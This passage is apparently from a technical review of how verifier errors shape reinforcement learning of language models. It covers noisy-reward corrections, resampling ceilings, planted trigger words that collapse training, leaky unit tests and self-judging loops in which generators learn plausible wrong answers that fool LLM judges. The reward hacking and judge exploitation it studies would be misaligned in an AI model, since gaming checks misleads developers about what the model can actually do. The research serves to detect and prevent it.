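For any J above zero, the equation eventually takes w to zero. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow the generator's training but leave its final accuracy unchanged. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The experiment supports the claim about direction but couldn't confirm the one about final accuracy, because the runs stopped while accuracies still differed by up to 6.2 points among the settings with J above zero. The researchers say they remain agnostic about where longer training would end.

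The result also requires the generator to produce some right outputs already. If w is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, since GRPO has no right output to make more probable. Improvement is also very slow when right outputs are rare. With a perfect verifier, w falls about 127 times more slowly at an accuracy of 1% than at 50%. If one output in a thousand is right, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right one.

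J must also be positive on the problem being trained. Even if J is positive on average, the verifier can accept wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones on some problems, and the generator would get worse on those. The derivation also assumes small training steps. Finite groups add random movement around the predicted path, and larger groups add less.

Developers often penalise the generator for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in the experiment. With it on, w settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. If J is positive, this value of w is above zero but below the starting model's error rate, and it is higher when the signal J/σ is weaker. Random errors can then lower the generator's final accuracy as well as slow its learning.

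### Correcting the reward for known error rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues try to correct for the verifier's errors during training. The true reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. They model the verifier as a noisy channel that randomly flips this reward before the generator observes it, changing 0 to 1 at the rate FPR and 1 to 0 at the rate FNR. The average observed reward is therefore FPR for a wrong output and 1 − FNR for a right one.

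Their backward correction reverses this:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The denominator equals J. With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.05, the reward for an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 1.059, and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.10/0.85, or about −0.118. A correct output then earns an average of 0.95 × 1.059 − 0.05 × 0.118 = 1, and a wrong one earns an average of 0.10 × 1.059 − 0.90 × 0.118 = 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but their averages equal the true rewards.

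If the developer believes the FPR is 0.02, perhaps because someone measured it on easier mistakes, the corrected reward is 0.98/0.93, or 1.054, for an acceptance and −0.02/0.93, or −0.022, for a rejection. Right outputs still average 1, but wrong ones average 0.086 instead of 0. This does little harm because right outputs keep a large advantage. Overestimates are riskier. If the developer assumes an FPR of 0.40 and an FNR of 0.50, the denominator shrinks to 0.10, so an acceptance earns +6 and a rejection −4. The gap between right and wrong outputs grows from 1 to 8.5, and the random variation grows with it. If the assumed rates add up to more than 1, the denominator turns negative and rejections earn a higher reward than acceptances. Cai and colleagues' implementation keeps the denominator above a small positive number.

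The forward correction needs only the FNR. It replaces the reward with a weight that multiplies the output's push on the generator. The weight is FNR for an accepted output and FNR − 1 for a rejected one, or +0.05 and −0.95 in the example. For right outputs, the weight averages 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so they receive no push on average. For wrong outputs, it averages 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.85, which is −J. As wrong outputs become less probable, right ones become more probable. The FPR changes the size of the push on wrong outputs but not its direction, provided that J is positive.

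GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel either correction. In the earlier group of eight with two acceptances, normalisation gave +1.73 and −0.58. The backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.059 and −0.118. Subtracting the new average removes the shift, and dividing by the new standard deviation removes the stretch, which leaves +1.73 and −0.58 again. The forward weights differ from the original rewards only by a constant, so normalisation gives the same values for them too. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values to the training step without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward correction they don't subtract the group's average either.

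### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues first trained models on maths problems with artificial verifier errors, at an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on error-free rewards. They then trained with a real rule-based checker and estimated its FNR by having a second verifier recheck some of its rejections. The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

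| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the plain checker. But when each model had eight attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, the plain checker did slightly better for two of the four models.

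It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already pushes the generator in the right direction on average, since right outputs earn 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10 in the example. The correction changes the size of that push, which matters mainly for its balance against the KL penalty. The corrected runs also dropped part of GRPO's normalisation, and that change could have helped by itself. When the true FNR was 0.20 and the researchers supplied values from 0.10 to 0.30, the forward correction's accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that a rough estimate may be good enough, but also that the exact rate contributed little to the gain.

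Uncorrected errors did more damage in some of these tests than the equation of motion would suggest. In one test, the FPR was 0.20 and the FNR was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. The forward correction raised accuracy to 31.9% and the backward correction raised it to 31.2%. In another test, noisy maths training reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while error-free training left it unchanged. The equation covers only accuracy on the problem in training, so it cannot capture a loss elsewhere.

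### Why resampling has a ceiling

A developer can also use a verifier without training the generator, by drawing new outputs until the verifier accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit the accuracy of this method, however many outputs the developer draws.

For a single problem, let p be the chance that an output is right. Each attempt has three possible results. The generator produces a right output that the verifier accepts, with probability p × TPR, or a wrong output that it accepts, with probability (1 − p) × FPR. Otherwise the verifier rejects the output and the developer tries again. Rejections only delay the outcome, so the chance that the first accepted output is right is

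p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

As the developer allows more attempts, the chance of ending with a right output approaches the verifier's precision on that problem. For the earlier verifier, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, the precision is about 0.70 at p = 0.2. The chance of ending with a right output is 0.19 with one attempt, 0.56 with up to five and 0.67 with up to ten.

Raising the TPR to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 0.71, while halving the FPR would lift it to 0.83. With an FPR of zero, the ceiling is 1 for any TPR above zero, so false negatives would only increase the number of attempts needed. The ceiling is much lower for hard problems. With the same verifier and a p of 0.01, only 9% of accepted outputs would be correct.

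Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect by using the unit tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier and checking the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match that accuracy. A lower p reduces precision even without a higher FPR, so this result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a language-model verifier accepted a larger share of a strong generator's wrong answers.

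Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to accepted wrong programs. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a right program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation cost nothing. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where accepted programs were more often wrong.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, training is not bound by the resampling ceiling because it changes p, the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with the same verifier, precision rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Resampling does not change p, and it stops at the first accepted output, so a single false positive becomes the final answer. In training, a false positive makes a wrong output slightly more probable, but the verifier rejects similar outputs nine times out of ten,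 and over many updates the rejections outweigh it. This averaging works only if the errors are random. The resampling ceiling also applies to systematic errors, provided the FPR is measured on the wrong outputs that the generator produces for the problem in question.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report small losses at fairly high noise levels. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would flip every test result for the whole group of programs. The average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at noise rates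 of 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

These figures don't carry over directly to a verifier that errs independently on each output. Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every GRPO advantage in it. At a 10% noise rate, nine groups in ten are unaffected and one pushes the generator in the opposite direction, so the average push is 80% of the error-free one. With independent errors at the same rate, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong verdict. Each wrong verdict changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which alters the advantages of all eight outputs.

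Plesner and colleagues compared whole-group flips with flipping each program's results separately, both at 10% noise. Qwen3 8B ended at 0.884 without noise, 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.863 with separate flips. For GLM4 9B, the figures were 0.884, 0.895 and 0.835. Separate flips, which are closer to the random errors in Rad and colleagues' theory, did more damage, but the separate-flip results come from only one or two runs per model.

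Part of the apparent tolerance may also come from the rewards the researchers left intact. A response without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25, even in a flipped group. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so the model could improve just by learning the format. Plesner and colleagues say they can't separate this improvement from better programming with the records they have. The untrained model scored only 0.487, so a loss of 2 points is small beside a gain of about 40. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.10 removed 2.2 points from a possible gain of 8.0.

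Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training on incorrectly annotated data lowered performance by up to 11.4%. The losses grew with the share of noisy data. Rewarding only the correct format worked better than training on entirely noisy data.

The difference may come from whether an error persists. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, a checker that compares answers with it rejects the right answer every time and accepts any output that gives the same wrong answer. The TPR on that problem is 0, so J can't be positive there, and further training doesn't average the error away. If a fifth of the reference answers were wrong, the pooled J could still be close to 0.8, because the checker would be accurate on the other problems. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at every encounter and state that their controlled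 experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

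## What systematic verifier errors do to the generator

A generator can learn to exploit a systematic verifier error even if the error is rare at the start of training. Suppose a verifier accepts every right output and any wrong output that contains a certain phrase. At the start of training, 20% of outputs are right, and the phrase appears in 0.1% of the wrong ones. The verifier's false positive rate is then 0.001, and its Youden's J is 0.999. A developer who tested it on 1,000 wrong outputs would have a 37% chance of finding no false positives.

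If errors at that rate were random, wrong outputs in a large GRPO group would receive −0.50 on average and right ones +2.0, so training would make every kind of wrong output less probable. With the systematic error, a wrong output that contains the phrase always receives +2.0, the same as a right one, so more training doesn't average the error out.

The table gives the starting point and two ways in which training could end.

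| Per 100,000 outputs | Start | Generator learns the phrase | Generator learns the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20,000 | 20,000 | 99,602 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 80 | 79,200 | 398 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 79,920 | 800 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FPR | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Youden's J | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the last column, training has removed every wrong output that the verifier could reject. The only wrong outputs left contain the phrase, so the FPR is 1 even though 99.6% of outputs are right. An FPR near 1 means that the generator can no longer learn anything from the verifier, but the damage depends on how accurate the generator was by then. The result in the middle column also requires the generator to write the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it. With 256 outputs per training step, the phrase would at first appear about once every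 five steps.

### Controlled errors on an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They checked each answer exactly to get trusted labels, then altered the check's verdicts to create each error pattern. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Every step used 64 new problems with four outputs each, so they could track accuracy, FPR and FNR on the training outputs.

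They sorted the results into three outcomes besides normal training. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off at a lower value. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows the trained models' accuracy, in per cent, on 500 fresh problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
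|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal |
| Random errors, FPR 0.50 | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random errors, FNR 0.50 | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
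| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

The labels are approximate. When the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers, the model finished 13.5 points below its result with an error-free verifier, and the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have closed that gap.

The false positive rate of the two verifiers that accepted near misses rose almost to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every output then passed, so most groups provided no training signal and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, which Egashira and colleagues explain by saying that getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with reaching it.

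The two trigger words had different effects. Models trained with the "Certainly" error opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly, while those trained with the "python" error wrote Python-like code followed by an invented program output containing an arbitrary number. In both cases, training reinforced a whole way of answering along with the word. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of problems, close to the 91.0% it solved after error-free training. It could still find the right answers but gave them less reliably. After training with the "python" error, it solved only 4.0%.

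### Which features lead to collapse

To explain the contrast, Egashira and colleagues defined a feature's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the outputs that contain it. They calculate each output's advantage within its group, using the trusted labels instead of the faulty verdicts. In a group of four with two right outputs, for example, each right output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A feature found in both right outputs and one wrong output has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and a feature found only in wrong outputs has a conditional advantage of −1.

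The researchers then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate OLMo model with each. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
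| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy plateaued. When the advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase at the start. The model stopped writing "let me verify" and learned the task almost normally, but when the phrase was "reason step by", it ended up repeating the prompt endlessly without answering.

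This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because each phrase had only one run and the phrases differ in more than these two respects. None was as rare as the 0.1% phrase in the earlier calculation. However, the researchers report complete collapse from a very low starting FPR, so a rare trigger isn't necessarily safe. They also found that single words followed the trend less consistently than phrases. Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning because calculating it requires trusted labels and a developer who already suspects the feature, and by then repairing the verifier may be simpler.

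### The limits of J as a forecast

Under random errors, training makes the generator worse only if J is negative. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so its J equals 1 − FPR and can't be negative, but accuracy still collapsed.

Suppose a generator answers 95% of problems step by step, with 20% accuracy, and the other 5% in code, with 2% accuracy. The verifier judges step-by-step answers correctly but accepts all code. Overall accuracy is 19.1%, the FPR is 0.06 and J is 0.94. Because code always passes and step-by-step answers pass only 20% of the time, training shifts the generator towards code. Once it writes only code, its accuracy is 2% and J is 0. If code had been right 30% of the time, the same shift would have raised accuracy to 30%, where it would have stalled. The starting J would have been about 0.96, so it would have given little indication of whether accuracy would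 rise or fall.

J can also rank two verifiers in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues took the near-miss verifier and halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so that it passed only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the starting FPR and raised J, but the FPR still climbed close to 1, and training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that a one-sided range teaches the generator to miss in one direction, whereas a two-sided range leaves the right answer in the middle. They didn't test this explanation separately.

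### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

False negatives never reward wrong outputs. As long as some correct outputs pass, the generator can learn to write in a form the verifier accepts. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formula marker, both models dropped the marker and ended within 0.5 points of error-free training.

Even a false negative rate that started close to 1 only delayed learning. In this test, the verifier rejected every correct answer that a language-identification program classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repetitive English words that the program did not classify as English. Accuracy improved for both models, although developers would probably not want either habit.

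However, the generator needs a way to avoid the error. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every output in some subject area, the generator receives no signal there and can't improve. Avoiding the error may also reduce performance. When the verifier instead rejected correct answers that lacked the formula marker, OLMo ended at 84.6%, about 9 points below its error-free result.

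### Errors that the generator fails to learn

Some systematic false positives did little harm because the models couldn't exploit them well. Egashira and colleagues made one verifier accept any output whose length fell within a set interval. In most runs the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the errors only slowed training. Wider intervals were easier to hit, as were intervals around 300, the average output length reached under error-free training.

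A trigger also had less effect when it worked less reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. At that rate, a wrong output with the trigger earns half as much on average as a right one, so correct answers have an advantage.

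The starting model mattered too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the FPR was zero and it learned normally. But it collapsed under near-miss verifiers that had only caused plateaus in the other two models, unless the verifiers accepted only answers within 0.01% of the right one. The researchers think this happened because the model could already get close to the answer, so the reward gave it nothing useful to learn from.

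For the main error patterns, the three outcomes recurred across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, although one near-miss plateau later turned into a slight decline. Replacing the faulty verifier with the exact check on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact check on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

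### Leaky tests in real use

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that already existed in the tests for MBPP, rather than planting errors as Egashira and colleagues did. MBPP is the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. Some wrong programs pass its three or so tests per task, and a follow-up project, MBPP+, provides about 105 extra tests for each task. Zhang preregistered the design and success criteria for the main comparison before collecting the data.

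Both arms of the experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The "leaky" arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the "hardened" arm rewarded those that passed the extra tests. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but this inflation had little visible effect on ability. On the held-out tasks, the hardened arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, so a 0.75-point gap, though small in absolute terms, could still be a substantial part of the improvement from training.

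Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The uncertainty is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in particular tasks. An earlier version of the audit rules had put the share at 68.84%. Many of the other rejections were errors in the extra tests, which rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required a different convention. This part of the study was exploratory, and it shows that the stronger verifier also had false negatives.

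### A check before training

Zhang also asked whether a developer could have found the leaks in advance. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran both sets of tests. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. This is 1 minus the original tests' precision on that task, using the extra tests' results as labels.

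A task's leakiness correlated strongly with how often false positives later earned reward on it. Across 216 tasks, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.80 (1 means the rankings agree exactly), and 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70.

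The check has limits as a forecast. It needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, and a sample of 16 programs misses rare mistakes. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean. The check predicts where false rewards will occur, but not how much they will harm the generator. It could still guide repairs, since the 18 worst tasks accounted for about half of the false positives.

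The correlation suggests that the generator mostly kept making the mistakes it had started with. False positives were about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. For 9 of 11 recurring mistakes, the untrained models' false positives contained the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the generator didn't learn to exploit the tests. The generator had opportunities to learn this, because in 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO could only push it towards wrong code.

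Verifier errors could still do some local damage to the generator. On the 47 held-out tasks with leaky tests, the hardened arm finished 1.60 points ahead. But five tasks produced 60% of that gap, and the difference was reversed in one of the other models.

### Stronger tests for software agents

A later experiment found greater harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that repairs bugs in real software projects in up to 100 rounds of commands and edits. They used a language model to find tasks whose tests gave full reward to a plausible but wrong repair, and to strengthen those tests. They then compared training with the original tests to training with the strengthened ones, on the same 4,889 tasks.

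On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the arm with stronger tests scored higher at every point of comparison. It reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the best score for the arm with the original tests was 55.5% through step 350. Yet the arm with the original tests appeared to master its training tasks faster. By step 250, it had solved 40.9% of them on all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the arm with stronger tests.

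The lower score doesn't prove that the agent had learned to exploit the tests. Liu and colleagues retired a task once all eight attempts passed, so false positives could remove a task before the agent had learned to solve it, and the lost practice might explain some of the gap. Most of the paper's comparisons used a single seed, and the researchers didn't identify which shortcuts the agent took. They checked that the strengthened tests accepted the reference repair and rejected the original bug, but they tried known wrong repairs on only 20 tasks, after producing the tests used in training.

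### Why the damage differs

The first two studies differ partly because error-free training produced a much larger gain in one than in the other. A plateau can't reduce the gain by more than its full size, which was 65 to 77 points on the arithmetic task but under 3 points in Zhang's hardened arm. On the arithmetic task, plateaus reduced it by 16 to 43 points. Zhang's result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in that setting but much weaker evidence against a plateau.

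Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies by whether the generator can find an error and reproduce it. Egashira and colleagues tested this directly by varying the trigger's reliability and using a model that never wrote "python". Applying the explanation to Zhang's result is partly conjecture. "Certainly" works on every sum, so every problem reinforces the same habit, whereas a gap in one MBPP task's tests usually rewards a particular wrong program that is useless on the next task. This difference would explain why false positives didn't spread, but neither study compared shared triggers with task-specific ones on the same problems.

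A second explanation is that an error's effect may depend on whether it conflicts with the task. The experiment with three-word phrases supports this for planted errors. The wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests looked like real attempts at the task, so they were more like near misses than like the invented outputs that "python" encouraged. Zhang didn't calculate the conditional advantage of these programs, so this comparison is also conjecture.

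Model size alone is a poor explanation, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model exploited the planted errors and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Naturally occurring test errors may become more harmful in larger models that can discover subtler shortcuts, but no experiment here isolates that effect. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent also worked on longer tasks, all chosen for their weak tests.

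Zhang tested the effect of training length more directly by training two other small models for 800 steps, and found no growth in false positives. The test was sensitive enough to make this convincing for one model, but for the other it would probably have missed a rise of about four points. Other errors may take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in language-model judges. Generators began to exploit six of them after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected with the task took longer to be exploited. No theory yet predicts these times or the eventual accuracy from initial measurements, because the existing analysis of GRPO covers only errors that don't depend on the content of the output.

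## How training against a verifier can raise its false positive rate

A language-model judge that sees a problem and a proposed answer but no reference answer may have an unintended, systematic tendency to accept wrong answers that look plausible. A generator rewarded by such a judge can get more answers accepted by making its wrong answers more plausible, even if it solves no more problems. Zhou measured this effect by checking a self-judging model against an answer key not used in its training.

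### A self-judging loop with a hidden answer key

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B acts as both generator and judge on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. In each of two rounds, it writes four answers to each of 128 training problems. It then grades every answer without a reference answer, and answers that score at least 0.5 out of 1 count as accepted. Zhou pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem and trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

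Both answers in a pair can be wrong. If the correct answer is 41, and the judge accepts 31 and rejects 37, the model learns to prefer 31 to 37.

Zhou checked whether the model's final answers were correct by comparing them with the benchmark's solutions on 1,319 separate test problems. These solutions never appeared in a prompt or a reward, so the check could not influence the loop. The model had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the judge to assess.

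| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| FPR | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Youden's J | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The final acceptance rate and accuracy are averages over three runs, while the final false positive rate and J come from the most conservative run. In that run, the judge's true positive rate stayed at about 0.96, so nearly all the extra answers it accepted were wrong. It accepted about 680 wrong answers before training and about 950 after.

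The judge and the generator are the same model, so the FPR could have risen because the judge became more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score the new answers to 128 of the test problems. Its FPR still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. In the same test, the FPR rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

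In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, so preference training alone does not cause the inflation. Accuracy rose by only 0.03, which shows that even true rewards barely improved a generator that was not allowed to reason. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge prevented learning, though the evidence that training raised the FPR is much stronger.

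### How large the gap can become

The acceptance-rate identity gives a limit on the inflation. Subtracting accuracy from both sides leaves

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

The first term on the right is the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Since the FPR is at most 1 and the FNR is at least 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou compared this limit, calculated from the accuracy before training, with the gap after it:

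| Setting | Starting accuracy | Limit | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning suppressed | 0.422 | 0.578 | 0.531 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

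The gap was small when the generator reasoned because it gave few wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted fewer answers than the generator got right.

If the limit is calculated from the accuracy after training, it follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could violate it. If it is calculated from the starting accuracy, it holds only if training doesn't make the generator worse. Zhou also multiplies the starting FPR by 1 − accuracy to get a risk score for ranking settings before training, but the score didn't rank the model sizes correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but ended with a larger gap than the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.35.

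Inflation also depended on the random seed. Gemma-3-12B took both roles in five runs that differed only in their seed. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the FPR rose. One run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a training loop is safe.

### An independent test with separate judges

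Zhou's study is a single preprint that covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and suppresses reasoning in its main setting. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the effect under different conditions. Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models against separate, frozen judges, in 12 generator-judge pairings. The models wrote out their working on GSM8K problems. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers at the start and kept it fixed. The table shows six of the pairings, all with the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, whose accuracy on test problems started at 0.33.

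| Judge | Starting FPR | FPR, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

The false positive rate rose in all 12 pairings. It rose less for larger judges than for smaller ones from the same family, but final rates among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.47 to 0.89. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to have smaller increases. Gupta and Joshi say that the frequency of exploitable false positives under reinforcement learning has not yet been measured directly, and these runs begin to measure it for small models.

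Accepted answers can contain ordinary arithmetic errors. One had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge scored it 0.82.

No pairing gained more than 0.04 in average test accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator gained 0.054 when known answers were the reward, so the judge seems to have prevented some learning for that model. The smaller generator had no detectable gain even with known answers. Accuracy fell under weak judges, which allowed the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy to exceed the limit based on starting accuracy. The OLMo-2-1B judge came to accept nearly every test answer when only 2% were right, a gap of 0.98 compared with a limit of 0.67.

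### Why a panel of judges accepts the same errors

A developer might hope that a judge from another family would catch what the first one misses. Zhou had other models score Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after training:

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
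| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The other judges' false positive rates all rose, even though the generator had never trained against them. Llama was affected least, and its J fell partly because it accepted fewer right answers than before. A panel that required all three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs. It also rejected about 36% of the right answers.

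Zhou explains this by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a generator's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.9 and an implausible one with probability 0.1. Each judge then has an FPR of 0.50. A panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do has an FPR of (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or about 0.37. This is higher than the 0.5³, or about 0.13, it would have if the judges' errors were independent, because the answers that fool one judge tend to fool the others. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, each judge's FPR rises to 0.90 and the panel's rises to 0.73.

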